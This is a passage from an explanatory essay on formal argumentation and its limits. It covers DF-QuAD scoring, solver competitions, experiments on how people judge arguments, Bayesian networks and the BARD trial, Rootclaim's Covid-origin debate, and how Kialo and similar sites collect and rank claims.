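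Carneades, which Thomas Gordon, Prakken and Douglas Walton described in 2007, adds two ideas from law, the first of which is the burden of proof. The person entering an argument marks each premise as one of three types. An ordinary premise needs support from its proponent, an assumption holds until someone questions it, and an exception counts only if the opponent establishes it. Suppose nobody at the council can find the calibration records. The engineer's argument fails if "the gauge was in calibration" is an ordinary premise, but succeeds if "the gauge was out of calibration" is an exception.

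The other idea is the standard of proof. In a later version, Gordon and Walton had an audience give each argument a weight between 0 and 1. A claim meets the preponderance standard if the best argument for it outweighs the best argument against it. The clear-and-convincing standard also requires the best supporting argument to exceed a set weight and to lead the best opposing argument by more than a set margin. If the best argument for closing the bridge weighs 0.7 and the best argument against weighs 0.5, the claim meets the preponderance standard. It fails the clear-and-convincing standard if the required margin is 0.3. A council might reasonably use the lower standard for closing a bridge for a week and the higher one for demolishing it.

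### Degrees of strength

Some objections are devastating and others barely matter, so simply accepting or rejecting an argument loses a lot of information. Researchers have therefore proposed many graded rules, which give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) names DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016, as one of the two most popular. DF-QuAD lets arguments support one another as well as attack. Each argument X starts with a base score, τ(X), which is its strength before anyone responds to it.

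*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out the formula in two stages. The first combines the final strengths x₁, …, xₖ of all the arguments attacking X into one number:

v⁻ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ)

If X has no attackers, v⁻ is 0. The same calculation on X's supporters gives v⁺. The second stage adjusts the base score to get the final strength, σ(X):

- If v⁻ = v⁺, then σ(X) = τ(X).
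- If v⁻ > v⁺, then σ(X) = τ(X) × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)).
- If v⁺ > v⁻, then σ(X) = τ(X) + (1 − τ(X)) × (v⁺ − v⁻).

If A, B and C have base scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, C stays at 0.6 because nothing attacks it. C's attack reduces B to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and B's attack reduces A to 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56. Without C, B would stay at 0.5 and reduce A to 0.35.

The arithmetic is reproducible, but the results need careful interpretation. Suppose the council will act on any argument that ends above 0.5. A passes, but would fail if C's base score were below about 0.43. If somebody enters the calibration objection twice in slightly different words, the combined strength of the two copies is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and A falls to about 0.45. Weak objections also add up. Ten unanswered objections of strength 0.1 each would take A from 0.7 to about 0.24, lower than a single unanswered objection of strength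 0.5 would. This may be fair if the ten are independent, but an advocate can easily write ten versions of the same complaint.

The formula also gives odd results at the other extreme. If X has an attacker and a supporter that each have a strength of 1, v⁻ and v⁺ are both 1 and X keeps its base score, however many arguments people add on either side. This is one way DF-QuAD violates a property called strict monotonicity. *Argumentation for Common Ground* notes that the rival method QEM has this property.

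A more basic problem is whether the base scores mean anything. According to *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026), researchers have taken them from experts, predefined criteria and users' votes, and some have started with arbitrary values. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) found no standard method for deriving them from an argument's structure. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) still describes the choice of starting strengths as underexplored, and says that most earlier work used small graphs prepared by hand. A's final score of 0.56 is not a probability, because the formula doesn't tie it to how often arguments of that strength turn out to be right.

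### How hard the computation is

The grounded extension is easy to compute. Each round of the calculation adds at least one argument or stops, so a framework with n arguments needs at most n rounds that add anything. The other rules can require a search through a huge number of sets, because n arguments form 2ⁿ of them. Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres in 1996, and Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon in 2002, established the main results for preferred and stable extensions:

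| Question about an argument | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in at least one extension? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is it in every extension? | Polynomial time | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

In an NP-complete problem, a "yes" answer is quick to verify, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. An admissible set containing an argument is enough to show that the argument is in some preferred extension, and anyone can check that set against the list of attacks. In a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer is quick to verify. Deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension is harder, because even a "no" answer is difficult to check. Someone who offers a preferred extension without the argument must also show that no larger admissible set contains that extension.

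Programs perform well in practice. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) has compared them since 2015, when *System Descriptions of the First International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (2015) listed 18 entries. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, reports on the 2025 competition, which used 322 frameworks of at least 100 arguments each and allowed 20 minutes per problem. A program's score is its average time in seconds, with each failure counted as 2,400. The program mu-toksia was the best at finding whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension. It averaged 88 seconds, so it failed on at most 11 of the 322 frameworks. On the harder question of whether an argument is in every preferred extension, it averaged 127 seconds, which means at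 most 17 failures.

For many answers, a program had to supply a witness, such as an admissible set containing the argument, which the organisers checked separately. Lean works in a similar way. The checks are useful because programs can give wrong answers. ICCMA's *Results and Data* flags one program for some erroneous outputs, and two others disagreed on one problem in a separate track for frameworks that change over time.

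Most of the competition's frameworks come from generators that produce random graphs or translate other computing problems, so these scores are weak evidence of how solvers would perform on human debates, which are probably easier. For 2025, the organisers added a generator inspired by a real application to their track for assumption-based argumentation, a relative of ASPIC+. They described its problems as computationally simple for the competition's tasks. A map of a public debate may have thousands of items, but if it is mostly a tree, a laptop can find its grounded extension almost at once.

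### Whether people judge arguments this way

If people reject the verdicts these rules produce, either the people or the rules are at fault. Rahwan and colleagues tested the pattern seen in the bridge dispute, in which one argument defends another by attacking its attacker. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and gave them six sets of three arguments, including the one about Alex's battery. Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 when they saw that argument alone, 4.0 when they also saw the attack on it, and 5.2 when they saw the reply to the attack as well.

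The direction of each change fits Dung's theory, but the incomplete recovery doesn't, because under his rules the rescued argument is as acceptable as one that nobody attacked. The gap seems real, since it appeared again when Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the study online with more people. Among the 103 who finished, the average was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the rescue.

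The cause of the incomplete recovery is less clear. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that seeing one objection prompts people to think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues reasoned that, if so, showing all three arguments at once should raise the final rating, but it didn't. The answers to the attacks may also not have been very good. When Rahwan and colleagues tested them on a separate group of 18 people, the answers lowered the attacking arguments' average rating only from 5.1 to 4.1, which is still about the middle of the scale. If the attack keeps some force, an incomplete recovery is sensible. DF-QuAD produces the same pattern for the bridge, where A goes from 0.7 to 0.35 and back up to 0.56.

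Rahwan and colleagues also gave 47 people new sets of arguments. Some saw a single answer to the attack, and the rest saw two answers that contradicted each other, as in the example where Cody is either a rabbit or a cat. Confidence in the attacked argument recovered about equally in both groups, which favours the preferred rule over the grounded one.

Later experiments complicate this. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, asked 61 students to imagine an island where some islanders lie about buried treasure. In each argument, an islander gave a location for the treasure, and in many the islander also called another islander untrustworthy. The students saw the arguments with a diagram of the attacks and marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. They then discussed the arguments in small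 groups and answered again. Across 12 frameworks with a total of 60 arguments, CF2 predicted 75.5 per cent of the final answers, the grounded rule 75.0 per cent and the preferred rule 68.4 per cent. Choosing at random among the three labels would match about 33 per cent.

The grounded rule's score overstates how well it captures students' reasoning, because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, and a student who answered "undecided" whenever an argument seemed difficult would match it most of the time. Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose answers were often inconsistent, and found that 22 of the other 49 had answered in line with the grounded rule. For the remaining 27, CF2 predicted 79.8 per cent of answers, compared with 73.7 for the preferred rule and 73.1 for the grounded rule.

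Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, had 130 students draw the attacks themselves before judging the arguments. Students drew 64 per cent of the attacks the researchers had intended when working alone, and 80 per cent after discussion. Their final verdicts matched CF2 in 72.4 per cent of cases, the preferred rule in 68.0 per cent and the grounded rule in 49.2 per cent. CF2's lead over the preferred rule is weak evidence because it comes from only two arguments in a single set, which 25 students judged. More surprisingly, CF2 and the preferred rule predicted students' verdicts better from the researchers' graph than from the students' own, so students may draw a map and then judge the arguments without using it.

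In these studies, the researchers wrote the arguments to make the attacks clear. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, used dialogues closer to ordinary talk. They recruited 69 people online to read one or both of two five-step dialogues about flu vaccines. At every step, participants rated each statement and said which statements were reasons for or against others.

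In the dialogue about vaccinating hospital staff, no more than half of the 40 readers at each step identified all the attacks Polberg and Hunter had intended, and at the last step only 30 per cent did. Only seven readers got them right at all five steps. The first step had two statements, one saying that hospital staff don't need flu shots and the other that the shots would be good for them because they meet the virus so often. Eighteen readers marked the second statement as a reason against the first, and another 18 marked it as a reason for it. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion about the task, which is plausible, since most readers later marked it as an attack. Most readers recognised which statements were related but had trouble saying whether one supported or attacked the other, which is the information Dung's method needs.

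Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues question whether experiments like these can show that a rule is right or wrong. People reason badly about probabilities, but nobody concludes that probability theory is mistaken. Their doubt seems correct for the rules themselves, but for a tool meant for people, it matters a good deal whether users agree about the attacks and see that the verdict follows from them.

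### What the verdict depends on

Once the arguments, attacks and base scores are fixed, every calculation in this section has an exact answer that anyone can reproduce. But all of these rules take into account only the attacks that someone has entered. Suppose somebody discovers that a technician did set both gauges against the same faulty standard, and enters this as an argument D that attacks C. Now F(∅) = {D} and F({D}) = {B, D}, and the calculation stops there. B is accepted, while C and A are rejected. DF-QuAD gives a similar result. If D has a base score of 0.8, C ends at 0.12 and B at 0.44, and A drops from 0.56 to about 0.39.

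The new verdict means only that this argument for closing the bridge has failed. The cracks may still be there, and the bridge may be unsafe. D can have this effect even if it is false. In Dung's framework an argument that nobody attacks is always acceptable, so the haulage firm could invent the story about the technician, enter it just before the vote and win. ASPIC+ would require the firm to state its premise, and Carneades could place the burden of proof on the firm, but in both systems a person still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. To find out whether D is true, the council would have to ask the technician or have someone test the gauges again.

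## Attaching probabilities to an argument

After all the objections and replies, the councillors still don't know how likely it is that the bridge has dangerous cracks. The map shows that a gauge reading supports the claim but not how strongly, and neither the verdict "accepted" nor the graded strength of 0.56 is a probability. To weigh the risk of a collapse, the council needs a method that produces probabilities.

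A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables, such as whether a bridge has dangerous cracks and whether a gauge reports them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. When someone enters evidence, the software updates the probabilities of all the other variables. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) calls an argument map "non-parameterized", meaning that it has the structure without the probabilities.

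The arrows in a causal network usually point the opposite way to the lines on an argument map. On a map, the line goes from the gauge reading to the claim about cracks, because the reading is a reason to believe the claim. In the network, the arrow goes from the cracks to the reading, because cracks cause readings. The software then works backwards from effect to cause.

### The bridge as a network

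The simplest network for the bridge needs three numbers. Suppose one in ten bridges of this age and type has dangerous cracks, so the probability of such cracks before any reading (the prior) is 0.1. The gauge reports cracks with probability 0.9 when they are present (its true-positive rate) and 0.2 when they are absent (its false-positive rate).

Now imagine 1,000 such bridges. A hundred have dangerous cracks, and the gauge reports 90 of them. The other 900 are sound, but the gauge reports cracks in 180. Only 90 of the 270 reports are correct, so after one reading the probability of dangerous cracks is 0.33. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds:

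odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 2.

If a second gauge also reports cracks, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds go up by another factor of 4.5 and the probability reaches 0.69. If the second gauge always repeats the first one's reading, right or wrong, it would have reported cracks whether or not there were any, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.33. If it would repeat a false alarm 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 and the probability rises to 0.43.

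This difference changes whether the council should close the bridge. Suppose that dangerous cracks bring a 1-in-250 chance of collapse that month and that a sound bridge has none. With the earlier costs of £100 million for a collapse and £200,000 for a month's closure, closing the bridge avoids an expected loss of £400,000 times the probability of cracks, so it is worth the cost only if that probability is above 0.5. The council should therefore close the bridge after two independent readings, but not after two that share their errors.

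### Two explanations for one reading

The haulage firm objects that the gauge was out of calibration, which is a rival explanation of the reading. To include it, suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the gauge is out of calibration and therefore shows cracks in every bridge. When calibrated, it never gives a false alarm and detects 87.5 per cent of dangerous cracks. These figures give the same error rates as before.

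A report of cracks now raises the probability of both explanations, from 0.1 to 0.33 for cracks and from 0.2 to 0.74 for bad calibration. If the records then show that the gauge was out of calibration, the probability of cracks falls back to 0.1, because the fault fully accounts for the reading. This drop is called explaining away. Likewise, if an inspector sees the cracks, the probability of a calibration fault falls from 0.74 to 0.22. In Korb and colleagues' example, a wet lawn makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, but learning that it rained makes the sprinkler less likely again. Psychologists on their team found that people have trouble lowering the probability of the second explanation.

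The network and the attack graph can now be compared on the engineer's argument (A):

| What the council knows | Attack graph's verdict on A | Probability of dangerous cracks |
|---|---|---|
| One gauge reports cracks | Accepted | 0.33 |
| Two independent gauges report cracks | Accepted | 0.69 |
| A second gauge only repeats the first | Accepted | 0.33 |
| One gauge reports cracks but was out of calibration | Rejected | 0.10 |
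| That gauge was out of calibration, but a second, independent gauge reports cracks | Accepted | 0.33 |

In the attack graph, the second gauge simply restores A. A is accepted in four of the five rows, although in three of those the bridge probably has no dangerous cracks. In the one row where A is rejected, the probability of dangerous cracks only returns to the prior of 0.1.

To use a network, someone has to supply the probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024 unless the modeller simplifies. The software also accepts bad numbers. Korb and colleagues compare it to a calculator, which combines whatever people enter. A network can therefore help people check whether a conclusion follows from their own probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion is likely to be true.

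### BARD

Researchers at Monash University in Melbourne and three British universities built BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) so that small groups of beginners could build such networks together. A US intelligence research programme funded the work. The Delphi method collects judgments from a group whose members never meet. They answer anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own, usually with a facilitator who collates the results. Anonymity is meant to stop powerful or dogmatic members from swaying the rest.

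BARD divides the work into six steps. Members identify the hypotheses and evidence, choose variables, draw arrows between them, enter probabilities, test the network on different scenarios and write a report. At each step they must publish their own work before they can see anyone else's, and they can revise earlier steps. The software provides headings for the report and drafts a rough explanation of what the network implies.

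Korb and colleagues tested BARD on 256 people. They randomly assigned 198 to use it in 25 teams of six to nine, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Everyone received the same three problems over five weeks. Smoking and Cancer resembled an undergraduate exercise. Kernel Error required reasoning about explaining away, in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely, and Cyberattack required reasoning about dependent evidence. Markers gave a point for each correct answer and for each relevant observation in the written justification, with half points for partial ones.

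| Problem | Average score, BARD teams | Average score, individuals | Maximum | Glass' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 7.4 | 3.5 | 13 | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 18 | 2.2 (both parts) |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 16 | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22 | 1.4 (both parts) |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 | |

These effects are very large, but the raw scores are less impressive. Most of the individuals scored near the bottom, so their scores varied little, which makes Glass' Δ larger. On Cyberattack, an effect of 1.4 corresponds to about five points out of 38, and the BARD teams earned only 27 per cent of the points. Scores were low partly because the marking scheme rewarded observations that people often leave unstated even when they reason correctly.

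About half the participants dropped out, leaving 133 in the final week. Overall dropout was similar, at 52 per cent of the individuals and 47 per cent of the team members, but 29 per cent of BARD users left during training, compared with 12 per cent of the other group. People who found networks difficult may have left before anyone scored their work. Korb and colleagues attribute the early losses to BARD's longer training. They also argue that weaker members have little influence on a team's report, so losing them shouldn't have helped the teams much. That seems reasonable, and dropout alone is unlikely to explain gaps this big.

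Comparing teams with individuals is a more serious problem. About five people were active in each team, and each team submitted one report. Its facilitator could choose a single report or combine several. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people working separately will on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A group without networks could therefore have gained much of BARD's advantage by recognising its best report. Korb and colleagues didn't test groups using Google's software, though they think it highly unlikely that such groups would have beaten BARD on these problems.

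The two conditions differed in other ways too. To be paid, team members had to attend scheduled two-hour sessions and work on their reports, while individuals only had to hand in a report. BARD users learned to build networks. The individuals got a general guide to good reasoning and, in later webinars, pen-and-paper methods such as counting cases, as in the example of the 1,000 bridges. The markers might have recognised BARD's report template, so the researchers disguised 30 reports as coming from the other group. They detected no effect on the scores.

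An earlier experiment, reported in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020), avoids the problem with teams by having 59 people work alone in a laboratory. Of these, 29 used a version of BARD without group features and 30 used Microsoft Word. The BARD users earned 48 per cent of the marks and the Word users 32 per cent, a Glass' Δ of 0.85. On the questions explicitly asked in the problems, the scores were 48 and 20 per cent, a Δ of 1.62. Building a network therefore seems to help even without a group. The comparison is imperfect because the BARD users had up to three and a half hours of training, against an hour and a half for the Word users, and people were assigned to BARD or Word by the dates they had signed up for.

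Korb and colleagues report an average effect of 1.7, twice as large as in the earlier experiment, and take this as some evidence that working in groups adds to the benefit. But their teams earned 41 per cent of the marks on Kernel Error and Cyberattack, less than the 48 per cent that Cruz and colleagues' lone BARD users earned on a set of problems that included both. The effect was larger because the people without BARD did much worse, with 17 per cent instead of 32. Cruz and colleagues' participants may have scored higher because they tried harder, as they worked under exam conditions and could win up to £250. Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence for the group process, because people improved their choice of variables and arrows after seeing what they believed were other members' versions.

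All the problems in both main experiments had correct answers, and the problem statements in the BARD trial gave the exact probabilities. Korb and colleagues chose problems that suited Bayesian networks and say that estimating the probabilities still needs testing. An engineer might get usable figures for the bridge from inspection records, but someone has to guess the probabilities for an event that has happened only once.

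### Rootclaim's analysis of Covid-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, has been trying to apply Bayesian reasoning to disputed events since 2016. His website, Rootclaim, lists the competing hypotheses about an event, gives each a prior probability and sorts the evidence into groups. It then multiplies each hypothesis's probability by a factor for each group. If 60 per cent of guilty suspects would make a certain confession and 15 per cent of innocent ones would, the confession multiplies the odds of guilt by four. Fingerprints, DNA and footprints that all place a suspect at the scene go into a single group, so that the analysis doesn't count the suspect's presence three times. Analysts can also enter a probability that their assessment of a group is mistaken.

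The site's best-known analysis is Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020). It starts with a probability of 78 per cent that the virus passed naturally from animals to people, and 0.7 per cent that it was developed in a laboratory and escaped by accident. The rest is divided between a bioweapon and a natural virus that infected researchers. Three pieces of evidence then do most of the work:

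- The outbreak began in Wuhan, which has a major coronavirus laboratory. This divides the natural hypothesis by 20.
- The virus combines parts that resemble two different viruses. This divides it by 8.
- The virus has a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it enter cells and that related coronaviruses lack. This divides it by 8 again.

Together these make the natural hypothesis 1,280 times less likely relative to a lab escape. Most of the smaller factors also favour a lab escape, and the final probabilities are 89 per cent for a lab escape and 3.2 per cent for natural transmission.

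The arithmetic is correct, but the factors are judgments, which Rootclaim justifies in a few sentences each. When a reader asked how the analysis dealt with evidence that might be dependent, Rootclaim replied that sorting the evidence into groups solved the problem. But someone still has to decide which evidence belongs together. Suppose a single unusual event in nature could have produced both genetic features, so that the second deserves a factor of 2 instead of 8. The probability of a lab escape then falls from 89 to about 75 per cent. Another reader argued that leftover dependence hardly mattered because the factors were so rough. But random errors in many factors partly cancel out, while counting the same evidence twice always favours the same side.

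### The $100,000 debate

Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions, and Peter Miller, a programmer who thought the virus had a natural origin, accepted. They debated in three long sessions before two judges, one with a background in microbiology and the other an applied mathematician. In 2024 both judges decided for Miller. Scott Alexander, the blogger who turns down argument-mapping projects, watched the debate and reviewed it in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*.

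The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at a Wuhan market that sold wild animals, and much of the dispute was about how likely a leaked virus was to first appear there. Miller argued that the chance was only 1 in 10,000, because about one in 10,000 of the city's residents worked at the market. Wilf put it at 1 per cent or more, because a busy indoor market was a much more likely place for an early cluster than its share of residents implied. He also pointed out that this probability is useful only as a ratio with the chance of the same event under a natural origin, which he put below 3 per cent.

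The market evidence favours a natural origin by a factor of at most 3 on Wilf's figures, but the factor could be in the thousands on Miller's. Rootclaim's published analysis had used a factor of 2 for the group of evidence that includes the market. Replacing that 2 with 10,000 changes the odds from 28 to 1 for a lab escape over natural transmission to about 180 to 1 for natural transmission. The calculation at least makes it easy to see where the two sides disagree.

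Wilf also argued that analysts should rarely use a figure as extreme as 1 in 10,000, because their own reasoning is more likely than that to contain a mistake. A DNA profile may match only one stranger in a billion, but laboratories mix up samples far more often. He is right, but it is hard to know how much to allow for such mistakes. Alexander points out that someone who lists 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, and gives each a 1 per cent chance, will conclude that it probably won't rise.

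Discounting can also put the more cautious side at a disadvantage. Wilf said he could have put the chance of the furin site evolving naturally at one in a million, but claimed only 1 in 20 to allow for error. He complains in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides, they in effect averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones. An advocate would gain by exaggerating if judges did this, but these judges said their verdicts didn't depend on the calculations. One doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate, and the other thought such methods made reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective.

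On one of his slides, Miller multiplied the probabilities of about 20 steps to get a result below one in a trillion trillion. Alexander uses it to show how dependence between steps can distort such a calculation. Perhaps there is a 1-in-10 chance that laboratory scientists would choose an odd version of the furin site, and a 1-in-20 chance that they would add another odd feature next to it. Multiplying gives 1 in 200, but scientists who do one unusual thing may well be testing unusual designs. If half of them would add the second feature, the combined chance is 1 in 20. Miller later convinced Alexander that the extreme odds had been a joke at Rootclaim's expense, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

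Alexander compared his own calculation with those of Wilf, Miller, the two judges and another viewer. The results spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's they spanned about seven, and the four people who hadn't argued in the debate still differed by a factor of 50. That is more than enough to turn an 80 per cent probability of a lab leak into an 80 per cent probability of a natural origin.

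Disagreement this wide has causes other than carelessness. The economist Andrew Levin later multiplied factors of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. Asked about this, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins* (2025) that the main difficulty was with the likelihoods, not the priors. Analysts choose different facts to count as data, and "lab leak" covers more than one hypothesis, including the escape of a natural virus from a sample and the escape of a virus that scientists had altered. These versions give very different probabilities for the furin site, so the probability of that site given a "lab leak" has no definite value until somebody decides how likely each version is.

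Wilf suggests treating strong evidence on both sides as a warning sign, because whichever hypothesis is true, the strong evidence against it must be a very unlikely coincidence. An analyst who finds 10,000-to-1 evidence in each direction has probably made a mistake. Alexander accepts this but adds that anyone who examines enough features of a virus will find a few striking coincidences.

Rootclaim paid the $100,000 but didn't change its mind. On its challenge page, the company puts the probability of a lab leak at 94 per cent and blames its loss on mistakes in how it structured the debate. New challenges take place mainly in writing, and each round allows 30 per cent fewer words than the last, so that neither side can win through sheer volume of text. The defeat doesn't prove Rootclaim wrong about the virus. According to *COVID-19 lab leak theory*, natural spillover is the main hypothesis,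 but the origin is not known for certain.

When the right answer isn't known, a better test of the method might be whether different people get the same result from it. Alexander suggests that Wilf train five people until he considers them as good at it as he is, then give them the same hard questions without letting them confer. They could all agree and still be wrong, but if their answers differed by a factor of 50, a reader would have little reason to trust any one of them.

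## How debate sites collect and rank arguments

Mapping a large public debate can take one person years. Debate sites divide the work among their users, who add claims and objections to a shared map. Most also let readers rate what others have written. Kialo, founded by the German entrepreneur Errikos Pitsos, works this way.

### One claim's path through Kialo

Suppose the council moves the bridge dispute to Kialo. The discussion starts with a thesis, "The bridge should close to lorries." Every later claim is a pro or a con under exactly one earlier claim, called its parent, so the discussion forms a tree. The engineer argues in a pro that a gauge detected dangerous cracks, and the haulage firm's manager wants to reply that the gauge was out of calibration.

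If the manager has only viewer rights, an admin must approve the reply before it appears. Editors can add, reword and move claims themselves. Kialo tells all contributors to make one short point at a time, back it with evidence or logic, and keep it directly relevant to the parent claim.

The manager enters the reply as a con under the gauge reading. Because the reply is an inference objection, it belongs under an unstated co-premise. But a Kialo tree has no co-premises, so the manager has to put it under one of the stated claims.

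Moderators then check the claim. According to *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates*, they don't allow questions, mere comments or duplicate claims, and they check that the author has correctly labelled the claim as a pro or a con. They either remove an unsuitable claim or publish it once the author has fixed it.

Other users can also suggest better wording, which moderators accept or reject. *Learning From Revisions* (2021) collected about 124,000 Kialo claims to study these changes, and *Claim Optimization in Computational Argumentation* (2022) reports that a revision improved the claim in 93 per cent of cases. An objection first written as an angry paragraph may therefore end up as one clear sentence, which is easier to answer.

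Finally, readers rate the claim's impact from 0 to 4 by clicking a meter above it. Kialo puts the highest-rated claims at the top, as Breitner (2020) explained to fellow members of a committee trying out the site.

### What the impact score measures

Kialo Edu's *About Voting*, a help page for the classroom version of the site, defines a claim's impact as its effect on its parent, the claim directly above it. Voters should consider the claim's veracity (how true or persuasive they find it) and its relevance to the parent. A thesis has no parent, so they judge only its veracity.

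The help page sums this up as "Impact = Veracity + Relevance", but voters enter only one number and the site doesn't record the two parts. Addition is also the wrong operation, and multiplication would fit better. "The bridge is green" could be perfectly true and completely irrelevant, and a sum would give it half the maximum score, though the same page says that such claims have little impact.

A single number also doesn't show why a rating is low. Voters might give the calibration objection a 1 because they believe the gauge was working properly, or because they think a small calibration error wouldn't matter. The firm would need to find the calibration records in the first case and explain how gauges work in the second.

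The impact score covers one claim at a time, so if the engineer answers the objection well, the objection's score changes only when voters rate it again. ArborVote's *Tallying Phase* describes a system that passes votes up the tree. It subtracts a claim's down-votes from its up-votes, then adds the totals of the pros beneath it and subtracts the totals of the cons. Suppose the engineer's argument has 10 net votes, the calibration objection 8, and the reply about a second gauge 5. The objection falls to 3 and the engineer's argument ends at 7. Without the reply, it would have ended at 2. As with DF-QuAD, a duplicate can change the result. If somebody posts the objection again and the same people vote for it, the engineer's argument falls to −1, so the system depends heavily on moderators removing duplicates.

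Kialo's ratings come from users who choose to vote, not from a random sample, and voters don't have to read the replies or sources first. In Kialo Edu, the classroom version, voters can see one another's votes unless an admin changes the setting. Kialo Edu warns that students may then vote with the crowd, or exaggerate their ratings to offset votes they disagree with. Kialo Edu's *Guided Voting* describes a mode that hides other people's votes and flags inconsistencies, such as a high rating for both a claim and an objection to it.

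Votes can show how much support a proposal has, which a map of arguments leaves out. In the exchange about Kialo on Breitner's committee, someone worried that if eight members liked a proposal and three disliked it for different reasons, the map would show three cons and no pros. Breitner replied that Kialo is for mapping arguments, and that its optional voting orders claims without letting a slight majority overrule a minority. This seems the right way to use the ratings, but a reader could easily mistake a nearly full meter above a claim for a verdict.

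### Which claims people rate highly

*GraphNLI* (2022) used a snapshot of Kialo from January 28, 2020, with 1,560 discussions. The discussions averaged 204 arguments each, or about 318,000 in all, but half had 68 or fewer, so a few very large debates account for much of the total. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) pairs opinions from Kialo with comments from Reddit to test language models. Kialo also offers a free version for schools, Kialo Edu, which it recommends for ages eight and up.

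Most claims get very few votes. *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie, 2020) covers 47,219 claims and 241,884 votes from discussions of 741 topics. Claims averaged about five votes each, but 59 per cent had fewer than three. Voters rated a claim's impact "high" or "very high" 46 per cent of the time and "no impact" or "low" only 29 per cent.

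Voters also disagreed a good deal. For just over half of the roughly 15,000 claims with at least five votes, no rating got a majority of the votes. Agreement improved when Durmus and colleagues merged the five ratings into three, which suggests that people often couldn't tell "high" from "very high". Even then, more than 60 per cent of voters agreed on a rating for only 49 per cent of these claims. A middling average score can therefore mean either that most voters found a claim moderately important or that they were split over it.

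Durmus and colleagues kept the 7,386 claims with that level of agreement and trained programs to predict whether people had rated each one low, medium or high. They scored the programs with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

| What the program used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always guessed the commonest rating) | 24.6 |
| Distance from the thesis | 26.1 |
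| Features of the claim's wording | 35.4 |
| Votes on the parent claim | 46.6 |
| The claim's text, read by the language model BERT | 51.5 |
| The claim's text and the three claims above it, read by BERT | 56.0 |

Kialo intends context to have some effect on ratings, because a claim's impact depends on its parent. Durmus and colleagues found identical claims with different ratings in different places. It is harder to explain why the parent's votes help predict a claim's rating. Claims under highly rated parents tended to get high ratings, and the program that used those votes wasn't told whether a claim supported or opposed its parent. This pattern makes sense for supporting claims, but a strong objection should usually go with a weak parent. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) found that being for or against the parent made little difference to a claim's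 rating, whereas the way the claim connected to the text before it did matter. Voters may partly be rating how interesting they find a whole branch of the debate, or good writers may gather in the same branches. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What other sites asked of their users

Debategraph, which opened in 2008, lets people edit a shared map and choose a type for each link. The types can record more than whether a point is a pro or a con, but users have to decide which type to use and may disagree about it. The site doesn't calculate probabilities from the map.

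Arbital relied on probability votes. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, started building it in January 2015 to a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Andreev (2018) recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that the plan was to start as a better Wikipedia, explaining difficult ideas, and add debate and ratings later. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers and perhaps 50 to 200 readers a day. The company raised $300,000 in August 2016 and turned to debate soon afterwards.

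The new design centred on claims. A blogger could give a proposition its own page and link to it from any post, and readers could vote on it with a probability or a degree of agreement. Readers could see where people agreed and disagreed without reading the same dispute in every post that mentioned the claim. A probability vote rates only whether a proposition is true, while Kialo's impact score also takes in relevance. At least for claims about events, readers can also check whose votes were accurate once the outcome is known. One of Arbital's pages covered the predictions on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog at the time.

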